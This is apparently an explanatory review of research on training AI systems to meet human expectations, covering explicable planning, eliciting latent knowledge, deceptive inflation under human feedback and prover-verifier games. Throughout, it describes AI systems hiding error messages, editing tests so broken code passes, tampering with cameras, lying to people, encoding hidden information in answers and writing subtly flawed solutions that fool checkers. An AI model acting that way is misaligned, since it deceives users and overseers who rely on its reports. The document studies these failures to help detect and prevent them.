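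People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's penalties for mistakes, which encouraged caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. The second reason is a problem for explicable planning in general, because these planners usually assume that a person expects whatever is optimal in that person's model.

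Explaining has its own drawbacks. Kulkarni and colleagues prefer conformity when an explanation would distract someone during critical work, or when the robot cannot communicate at all. Finding a suitable explanation can also take a long time. On one simulated bartending problem, Chakraborti and colleagues' planner took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two respects and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

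Sometimes the easiest solution is to change the surroundings. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a restaurant robot that cannot pass between two tables, although customers expect it to. Two barriers would lead customers to expect the longer route, and the restaurant would have to install them only once.

### Limiting what a robot may give up

Adding up cost and distance does not limit the harm a robot may accept in order to meet expectations. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that hands a box to a person. The person expects the robot to put the box at location A, which is close to them but next to a cup. If the cup contains water, the robot could tip it over and cause an electric shock, so the box should go to location B. A person who cannot see whether the cup contains water will expect A either way.

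Suppose the cup is full, and A is worth 40 and B 95 under the robot's model, but 100 and 80 under the human's. A planner that multiplies the human's values by λ and adds them to the robot's will choose A whenever λ is above 2.75. A smaller λ would avoid the danger here, but designers would have to choose it without knowing every hazard the robot might meet.

Hanni and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a constraint. If V_H(π) is the value of a policy π in the human's model and V_R(π) its value in the robot's model, the planner solves

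maximize V_H(π), subject to V_R(π) ≥ δ × V_R(π*),

where π* is the robot's own best policy and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If δ is 0.9, the planner accepts only options worth at least 85.5 to the robot, so it rejects A however strongly the person expects it. The constraint must hold from every possible situation, which means that it also holds at every step while the robot is acting.

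This protection depends on unsafe behavior having a low value in the robot's own model. If the designers had left electric shocks out of that model, the constraint could allow A. The method also requires both models and assumes that people expect whatever their own model ranks highest.

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) brought such limits to reinforcement learning. Gong and Zhang had added a learned expectation score to the task reward. The new method instead maximizes the expectation score while separately limiting safety risk and the loss of task performance. In the paper's tests, policies trained on expectations alone, or on a weighted sum, entered hazards that the user did not know about. The new method takes the learned expectation score as given, and its safety limit applies to the average risk, so it can still permit harm on a particular run.

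A weighted sum is not always dangerous. In Gong and Zhang's driving study, their method produced safe behavior that people preferred to the alternatives. The risk is greatest when people are unaware of a hazard and the expectation score counts for enough to outweigh it.

### Conforming to false beliefs

Even a safe robot can leave people with false beliefs. Gong and Zhang note that their objective gives the policy an incentive to avoid situations in which it or its surroundings would behave differently from what people expect. If the policy succeeds, people have fewer chances to find out that they are wrong. Similarly, if the robot in the damaged building clears the rubble and reports only the blocked route, the commander never learns of the gap in the wall, which a rescue team might need.

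In their conclusion, Kulkarni and colleagues list "being deceptive by conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations" among the behaviors that future work might explore. They describe this as an extreme case, not as a defect of their planner, but the planner could reinforce a wrong expectation without modification.

Other uses of these methods are openly adversarial. Zhang and colleagues point out that military planners could minimize the same scores to confuse an enemy. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss how a robot could lie by adapting the method it uses for explanations. The robot would still look for statements that make its plan seem best to the person, but they would no longer have to be true. Sreedharan and colleagues also consider lies that might benefit a team of people and robots, and warn that AI systems able to manipulate people's mental models could abuse those people's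 trust.

### From planners to language models

Parts of this approach could transfer to language models. People could mark which steps of an AI agent's work make sense to them, and a predictor could learn from those labels, much as Zhang and colleagues' model learned from labeled plans. Developers could also set a limit in advance on how much accuracy they were willing to lose, instead of using a weighted sum. For example, they could maximize an expectation score only among policies that keep at least 95% of the best accuracy achieved without that score.

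The greatest difference is how much developers know about the system's aims. The designers of an explicable planner write down its goal and its costs, so they can calculate exactly how much worse a plan becomes when it is changed to match expectations. Raising α changes which plan the robot chooses but leaves its goal the same. A language model has no such written goal, so developers must infer from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. If a policy meets expectations throughout training, developers cannot tell from its reward whether it has learned to do the task in a familiar way or to satisfy whoever is watching.

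This difference weakens the safeguards that work for planners. Hanni and colleagues' constraint compares each policy with the best one according to a model that covers every situation. Developers of a language model can apply such a limit only to results they can measure, so it offers no direct protection on tasks that nobody checks. Explanations are also less dependable, because a language model's description of its own behavior is another output and may be wrong, while a planner's explanation consists of facts from the model it uses to plan. Pres and colleagues had to train their models to make descriptions and behavior agree.

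The planners also operate in very small worlds. The simulated car had about ten kinds of action, and drivers' answers to eight questions were enough to build the human's model of the car. A chatbot can write almost anything, so an expectation predictor will often have to score behavior unlike any that people have labeled.

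## The objection: rewarding what observers believe instead of what is true

An expectation predictor learns from people's judgments, and people can judge only what they see. Someone who asks a coding assistant to repair a program will usually read its final summary and perhaps the test results, but not the hundreds of commands it ran. If the repair is wrong but the results look fine, a predictor fitted to that person's judgments will score the work as a success. Training will then adjust the policy to produce more work like it.

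### The argument in four premises

The objection to training against such a predictor runs as follows:

1. The predictor learns from judgments that people made with limited information.
2. Where what people saw differs from what happened, the predictor scores what they would believe.
3. Training favors policies that score well.
4. Tracking what people believe may be easier for a policy to learn than being reliable.

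If all this is right, training can produce selective reliability like that of system B in the earlier example.

The predictor cannot correct this problem by itself. Let *s* be everything the AI did and *o*(*s*) the part that people saw. If *o*(*s*) = *o*(*s′*) for two courses of action *s* and *s′*, people have no basis for judging them differently. A predictor that fits their judgments gives both the same score, even if only one of them did the job. Collecting more judgments of the same kind doesn't help, because they are all based on what people saw. Showing the predictor the full record of commands doesn't help either if the judges never saw it, because the best prediction of their judgment doesn't depend on what was hidden from them.

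Suppose the coding assistant can either repair the program or edit the tests so that the broken program passes. Users expect a pass, so a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If repairs pass 70% of the time and edited tests pass 95%, the average reward is 0.70 for repairing and 0.95 for editing. Training will therefore make editing more common, although any user who saw it would object. An edited test earns nothing when the user reads the code, so a policy that can tell which users do will learn to repair programs for them and edit tests for everyone else.

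The assistant only has to repeat what earned more reward in similar situations, so it doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone and may not even represent the user's beliefs.

### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems pursue their designers' goals, described a more general version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch through a camera but don't know how to work the machinery. One model takes the recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A second model, trained on people's evaluations of such videos, predicts how good they would think the outcome looks. A search program then picks the actions with the best predicted evaluation.

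The model of people's evaluations is similar to an expectation predictor, except that people judge whether an outcome looks good rather than whether they expected it. It has the same weakness. Some sequences of actions stop the thief, while others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. People can't follow the actions, so they give videos of both the same high rating.

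However, the prediction model must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the prediction model's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what people cannot observe.

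The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but it may not stay accurate on harder ones, because two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. If the AI keeps track of what is at every position in the vault, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person would conclude.

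| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | "Stolen" | "Stolen" | Yes |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering | "Stolen" | "Stolen" | Yes |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | "Stolen" | "Safe" | No |

The reporters give the same answers on every case people can label, so they earn the same rewards. If training happens to produce the human simulator, asking it questions gives no protection, because the search program can choose a plan that includes undetectable tampering and the simulator will still report that the diamond is safe.

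A policy trained to meet expectations does more than answer questions, but it can succeed in the same two ways. It can do the task well and let people see the result, or it can produce whatever would make them think it had done the task well.

### When people's mistakes follow a pattern

Christiano and colleagues point out that if people ever mislabel a case, training will favor the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more precise version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the AI can learn, then every AI that performs optimally under the training reward will give the answers the evaluator believes, not the ones the AI believes.

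Suppose engineers label 1,000 pieces of code as correct or incorrect and get 20 wrong because they always overlook the same kind of bug. An AI that reports the truth agrees with 980 labels, while one that has learned which bug the engineers overlook agrees with all 1,000. If the 20 mistakes were random, neither AI could predict them, and each would match about 980 labels.

Consistent mistakes in the labels therefore make the objection stronger than its four premises imply. With such mistakes, a model earns more reward by tracking what observers believe than by tracking what is true, whichever is easier to learn. Ease of learning decides the outcome only when the labels are correct, or wrong only at random, because both approaches then earn the same reward.

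Friedl and colleagues also consider perfect labels, where the engineers make no mistakes in training but would miss subtler bugs in other code. "Label the code correctly" and "give the label an engineer would give" then fit the training data equally well. If the training method does not select between equally capable AIs, it may produce one that follows either rule. No method that depends only on an AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI under these conditions.

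This result is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that training could produce the wrong AI, but not how likely that is. The proof also assumes an AI that makes the best possible choice under every change in conditions, which no real system does. And it does not rule out methods that examine an AI's internal computations as well as its behavior.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

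In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had already published. Each counterexample described a possible situation in which a training method would still produce a bad reporter. The center's *ELK prize results* describes the main proposals and gives new counterexamples to them.

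One idea was to penalize a reporter during training if its answers change abruptly when the AI's internal state has hardly changed. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, getting faster with each attempt. On the first nine attempts, the camera catches the screen going up. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage looks normal. Almost nothing in the vault differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator's answers barely change, but a human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" because the footage no longer shows the screen going up.

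The penalty works only if small changes in the AI's internal state correspond to small changes in the world. An AI might instead store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. A direct translator's answers would then change abruptly and often, and the penalty could favor the human simulator.

A more popular proposal was to reward the reporter for answers that help another AI with a task, such as working out the prediction model's internal state. A human simulator's answers contain only what a person could have inferred from the video, so they should be less helpful than the truth. But a reporter could hide extra information in its choice of words, just as two card players might agree that "lovely weather" means a strong hand. Developers could block this by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency.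 The reporter could still encode information in its answers about details the video doesn't settle. One such detail is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might use its answer to that question as part of the code.

Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable prediction models. For a simple model, direct translation may be the easiest to learn. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest, while switching to human simulation would take a larger one. The center compares this to a common view among machine learning researchers that an AI trained to be honest early will stay honest. But a more capable model might develop an entirely new way of predicting the world. The existing translator would not work for it, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be easier than learning another translation.

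These counterexamples show what each method relies on, such as an internal state that changes smoothly or a capability that grows without sudden shifts. Researchers can check how far trained models have these properties. The counterexamples do not show that the methods would fail on real systems.

### When hiding a failure earns more

The diamond example shows that an AI could learn to satisfy observers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when reinforcement learning from human feedback would reward an AI for doing so. In the paper's model, the AI sees everything that happens and the person sees only part of it. The person forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whichever outcome seems better on average, given that belief.

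In their main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The person sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and hiding the error message costs another point, because the person would rather know about it. The possible results are therefore worth:

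- 11 if both installations succeed;
- 1 if the assistant stops after the driver;
- −4 if CUDA fails and the log shows the error;
- −5 if CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error.

A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous, because the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. If the person considers these equally likely, they would value the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. That is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, even though a hidden failure is actually worth −5.

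Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that shows its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the person values it correctly. One that hides them is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the person values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training on the person's feedback will therefore favor hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where a policy looks better than the best one because people overestimate it more.

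Making the person more suspicious removes this incentive, but only once they think there is at least a five in six chance that a silent log conceals a failure. At that point the silent log looks as bad as a visible error. Strong suspicion also creates a different problem, which shows up when CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing and the person is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure:

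| Assistant's policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The bold figures mark the best policy by each measure. In the harder case, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the person would probably take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training instead favors an installation that will almost certainly fail, because the visible error proves that the assistant is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the policy gives up real value so that people don't underestimate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting documenting last week's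 work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

They also prove that any loss of this kind must involve at least one of these two failures, provided that the same events always produce the same log. Let *J* be a policy's true average value and *J*_obs its apparent value. If *E*⁺ is the average amount by which people overestimate the policy and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

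J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training selects a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse. Its *J*_obs is higher and its *J* is lower, so the left side of the equation is larger. This means that *E*⁺ must be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or *E*⁻ smaller, which is overjustification.

The theory is about people's preferences rather than their forecasts, but the same incentives would arise if a predictor of human expectations learned from the log. A log that showed no errors would satisfy a person who expected the assistant to avoid them. A policy might also waste effort demonstrating that it had done what the person expected.

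Lang and colleagues confirmed their predictions in small simulations. In the CUDA example, the trained policy switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where their formula predicted. The simulations test the mathematics more than they provide evidence about people, because the simulated person judged logs just as the theory assumes.

This example depends on the assumption that the person's belief about what a silent log means stays the same while the policy changes. If they knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and hid any errors, they would take a silent log to mean certain failure, worth −5. They would then value the hiding policy at its true value of 3 and prefer the open one. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value always match when the person reasons perfectly and knows the policy, though they regard this case as unrealistic. An expectation predictor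 is further from this case than a live judge would be, because it preserves what people believed about the AI before training changed the AI.

### Showing people more, or allowing for what they miss

How much the judges missed is an empirical question, and developers can influence the answer by paying for longer inspections, installing more sensors or using other AIs to point out problems. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes two hopes behind such efforts. One is that more sensors or experiments would reveal the tampering. The other is that covert tampering would resemble visible tampering, so an AI trained to report the visible kind would also report the covert kind.

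Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. The operator knows what was done to the camera even if observers can't tell. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong and lose reward. But one that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick an operator might think of, would get them right. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human operator understood.

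Giving the operator AI assistance extends this limit but doesn't remove it. Training might still produce a model that simulates a person better informed than anyone who supplied labels, instead of one that reports the truth. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that assistance can always keep up with the model being trained. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

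This limitation is serious for someone who wants a guarantee, but less so for most practical uses. A coding assistant that satisfies a team of experts with good tools would be much more reliable than one that satisfies a hurried user, even if the experts missed a few of the same errors.

The claim that the predictor scores what judges believe follows from how developers fit it, and they could fit it differently. If developers know what the judges saw and what the judges would have concluded from it, they can estimate what the judges would have wanted with full information. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

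The correction failed in the even-odds CUDA example. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Developers can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the feedback, and a learned reward could overvalue success when the assistant would have hidden an error. Even where the feedback is sufficient, developers need a good account of what people believe when they see a given output. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this account cause only small mistakes in the result, but beliefs vary between people, and nobody forms a complete picture of a complex system.

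Developers can also reward correct results directly, as with the separate bonus for correctness described earlier. Friedl and colleagues, who define an honest answer as the AI's own best guess, offer some support for this by proving that a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is right whenever it is honest. Rewarding true answers can therefore encourage honest ones, but developers can do this only when they know the truth.

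### Whether training would find the shortcut

That premise is hard to dispute as a general tendency, because reinforcement learning is designed to favor policies that score well. How strongly it holds in a particular training run is an empirical question. Training can reinforce only behavior that occurs, so if the coding assistant never edits a test, it is never rewarded for doing so. Developers may also stop training before a rare behavior becomes common. These limits are less reassuring in long runs. If one attempt in 10,000 involves an edited test, a run of a million attempts contains about 100 of them, each more likely to be rewarded than an ordinary repair.

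The claim that observers' beliefs are easier to track than the truth is the most uncertain of the four, and it is entirely empirical. A good argument against it is that a human simulator has to model how people reason, while an honest system only has to report what it has already worked out. If training favors simpler solutions, as it often seems to, it might favor honesty. Christiano and colleagues considered strengthening this tendency by penalizing complexity.

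The counterexample is an AI whose model of the world is far more detailed than ours. If it represents the world as atoms, it needs an elaborate translation to report how many people are in a room. But the human simulator stays the same size, because people's understanding has not changed. Beyond some level of capability, simulating a person would be simpler than translating.

They were more hopeful about penalizing slow computation. A direct translator can reuse what the AI has already worked out, while a human simulator has to reason through the evidence again as a person would. If the training questions required enough hard reasoning, the direct translator might be faster. They could not rule out that well-chosen questions would achieve this, and left it for future research.

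Language models complicate the comparison. They first learn to predict human writing, so they may already model much of what people believe before any further training starts. That would make a human simulator easy to learn. However, the same writing teaches them human concepts, which should make honest translation easy to learn as well. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models mostly think in the same concepts as people do, in which case the simplicity argument favors honesty. They also thought it possible that some of the models' thinking is quite alien, in which case the argument may favor simulation.

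### Counterexamples and forecasts

The Alignment Research Center rejects a method as soon as it finds one conceivable situation in which the method fails, however unlikely, so its counterexamples are not predictions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that such situations "may or may not come up in practice," and its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that a related extreme example may interest only theorists.

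Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works on present systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people in important areas, with little warning and little time to find another. They therefore look for a method that works in every case they can think of. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center later explored another approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It would identify the usual reason the diamond appears on camera, then test whether the same reason still applies in a new case. This would remove the need to trust a reporter's answers, but it requires a way to find and compare the causes of an AI's predictions.

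A developer deciding whether to train an assistant against an expectation predictor needs to know how often such training makes errors harder to see, how large those errors are, and whether better checking is worthwhile. The possibility that training could produce a human simulator is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Experiments can begin to provide an estimate by having people who don't know the right answers judge a model's work before and after training.

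## A third view: train the checker and the AI against each other

If developers fit an expectation predictor only once and the policy finds a kind of answer that looks right but isn't, the predictor will keep rewarding it. Developers could instead collect such answers, label them as wrong, retrain the predictor on them and let the policy try again. This approach accepts that a policy can fool the predictor, and uses each success to improve the predictor. It requires cases where somebody knows the right answer, because otherwise nobody could tell which answers had fooled the predictor.

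### Proofs that a weaker party can check

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which theoretical computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful *prover* makes a claim and offers evidence for it. A *verifier* with much less computing power, and no reason to trust the prover, decides whether to accept the claim.

Suppose the claim is that 8,051 can be divided by some number other than 1 and itself. Finding such a number takes some searching, but if the prover sends 83, the verifier can confirm it with one division. If 8,051 were prime, nothing the prover sent would pass the same test. The test therefore has two properties:

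- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, some prover can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier.

A verifier can achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. When the people watching the diamond on camera can't detect tampering, they are complete but not sound, because they accept faked footage as well as honest footage.

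Mathematicians designed the division test, but Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* whether two neural networks could discover such tests themselves. In their game, the prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier replies with a probability that the answer is "yes." The verifier is rewarded for giving the right answer a higher probability, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier gives "yes" a higher probability, whatever the right answer is. These rewards align when the answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no," so the prover learns both to explain and to mislead.

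### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether this game produces a good test depends on which player settles on a strategy first. If the prover goes first, the verifier can use any clue in the prover's messages. Suppose half the right answers are "yes," and the prover's loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes." If the messages reveal the answer, *p* falls towards zero whenever the answer is "no," and the loss grows without limit. If they reveal nothing, *p* is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. So the prover does best by sending uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone," after the disinformation tactic.

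Other arrangements fail in other ways. A verifier that sees the question before choosing a strategy can adopt the rule "always give this answer," which is useless for any other question. If both networks choose their strategies at the same time, before seeing the question, a complete and sound test is stable. But an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover is also stable, because neither network can do better by changing only its own strategy.

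The game works best when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before it sees the question, and the prover then responds. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the player who moves first has chosen the strategy that works best against the other player's best response. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier moves first in this way, the equilibria of their game are exactly the complete and sound tests.

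The checker also comes first in ordinary training against an expectation predictor, but developers fit that predictor to people's judgments of earlier behavior without considering how a policy will respond to it.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this proof holds only under restrictions, such as the prover always sending the same message for the same question. Without those restrictions, the game may have unsound equilibria, and a valid test may not be among its equilibria. They restore the connection between equilibria and valid tests with a different game, in which the two networks exchange several messages and the verifier's loss is its worst error instead of its average error. They also note that equilibria of this game are hard to find.

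Anil and colleagues tested their game on two very small tasks. In one, the verifier had to determine the color of a plus sign in a grid of 100 colored squares but could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the plus sign's location. When there was no plus sign of the color it was arguing for, the prover sent the location of the most similar pattern, which the verifier learned to reject.

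The verifier might have been accurate in training only because it had learned to recognize some habit of its prover. To test whether it was sound, the researchers froze it, then attacked it both by training the prover further and by directly adjusting the messages to make them as convincing as possible. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected all or nearly all of the false ones. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, accepted every false claim. An expectation predictor that has seen only honest work could be just as easy to fool.

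### Helpful and sneaky provers

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, adapted the game to written solutions to math problems. The verifier is a language model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. A larger language model plays two provers, depending on its prompt. The *helpful prover* is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the *sneaky prover* for wrong ones that do.

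Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution *z* to problem *x*. Checkability, as they define it, then combines their versions of the two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, the helpful prover's solution *h*(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every prover *s* of the same kind as the helpful one, if *s*(*x*) is wrong then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

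The aim is to decide whether to trust a model of a certain size and design, so soundness covers only provers of that kind. The verifier doesn't have to withstand a far more capable prover.

In the theoretical game, the verifier scores an even mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions and loses points whenever its score differs from the truth. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) depends on the verifier's score *v* and on *q*, which is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. Any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a more convincing one must earn more.

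Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first. Soundness follows because if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by writing that solution, and the verifier would then lose points. A verifier with zero loss against the best possible response therefore gives no credit to wrong solutions.

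This theorem assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem and always gives the same solution to the same problem, whereas a language model has limited abilities and chooses its words partly at random. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which is uncertain when the verifier is much weaker than the prover. And no theorem guarantees that training two large neural networks will find an equilibrium. The theorem is a reason to try the game, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

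### One round of training

The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school math questions with known answers, and the researchers added 100,000 similar ones written with ChatGPT. They used half the problems to train the verifier and the other half to train the prover, both of which were models from the GPT-4 family. A round had five steps:

1. **Collect solutions.** The original prover and the provers from earlier rounds solve problems from the verifier's half. The researchers keep equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
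2. **Train the verifier.** It learns to score correct solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. **Assign a role.** For each problem in the other half, a prompt asks the prover either for a clear explanation or for one with a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. **Reward the prover.** It writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, and a program checks the final answers.
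5. **Stop and start again.** In the main run, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. These solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models return to their original state for the next round.

The reward in step 4 departs from the theory. The researchers subtract the batch's average from each score. A solution at or below the average earns −1 whatever its answer. A solution above the average earns its adjusted score if it fits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. An invented batch of four solutions shows the effect:

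| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong, slightly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

Under this reward, the helpful prover loses more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong but slightly convincing one, which violates the theorem's first condition. Kirchner and colleagues chose it because training went better with it. They also tried a reward closer to the theory, with a fixed penalty for any solution that did not match the prover's role. With that reward, the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones by their style instead of by finding the error. The sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to succeed in later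 rounds.

### Harder verifiers to fool

With the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each successive round before its wrong solutions became convincing. This could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, since learning to be helpful might interfere with learning to be sneaky. The researchers therefore trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers, using three different rewards. These attackers also needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds.

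Larger verifiers resisted attacks better, with size measured by the computing power used in a model's initial training. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, while two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round against a verifier with a thousandth.

These attacks are a limited test of soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every possible prover from those that limit only average error over many tasks. The experiments do not provide the first kind. A failed attack shows only that one training method did not find a weakness in the time allowed. Kirchner and colleagues note that a fuller evaluation would include many other attacks.

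The size of the verifier also affected the solutions. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. When one of these provers was asked for the age of a girl's father, it repeatedly said it would define some useful notation and then gave an answer in dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the provers trained with it solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow.

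Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to judge the solutions, and that a sneaky prover may more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern is real, developers would need to keep the checker within a certain range of the policy's ability. People's ability to check does not grow with each new model, so a checker that imitates people could eventually fall below that range.

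In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) partly reproduced the game with openly available models, using a Llama-2 prover with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen2 verifier with 1.5 billion. By the fourth round, their sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores within the allotted training. They again used grade-school math but changed several details, including giving the sneaky prover the correct answer to avoid. They mainly proposed having a separate model rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check.

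### Whether people could check the solutions

A verifier's approval matters here only if it corresponds to something people can use. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid workers 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The workers saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in random order and got no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers excluded four workers who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgments.

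People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, it solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were about as easy to judge. But it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, whose solutions became hard to read.

The study included the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the improvement cannot have come from people accepting everything it wrote. The errors that remained did not become harder to see, which is encouraging for anyone worried about selective reliability. However, the researchers left out problems on which a prover was always right or always wrong, about a third of the total in each round. The results therefore don't cover problems that the prover never solved.

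People became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, although they still labeled a fairly high share correctly. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones tended to have a single hidden flaw in otherwise sound work. One divided 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers, gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so included the cost of four gallons instead of three.

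The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten people took part, with a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. Fatigue could explain why accuracy fell, but practice could not, because it would have raised accuracy in later rounds.

If the fall is real, the training made people easier to fool while making the small verifier harder to fool. The verifier learned from each round's deceptions, but the people received no such training. The helpful prover's solutions would be safer to rely on, but only for someone who knew the helpful prover had written them. Someone who received a solution from an unknown source would face more dangerous errors than before.

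### Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score. This is their closest experiment to training against an expectation predictor, because in both cases a policy earns reward for output that a learned model accepts, whether or not the output is right. They call this version *iterative Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

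They continued each round until the prover exploited the verifier so thoroughly that fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. They then gathered solutions from every stage of the run, kept equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, and added them to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Retraining generally delayed the collapse. With larger verifiers, the prover reached a higher accuracy before it fell. Larger verifiers also took fewer rounds to reach the point where 8,000 steps of training no longer caused a collapse, but only up to 1% of the prover's size. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's computing power gained the most. One with 0.1% sometimes became easier to exploit from one round to the next, and one as large as the prover gained less.

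When the researchers attacked the retrained verifiers with sneaky provers, only some had become harder to fool. One possible reason is that a prover rewarded only for its score will produce whatever text exploits the verifier, including text that no person would accept. The verifier may therefore get little practice at finding subtle errors in plausible work.

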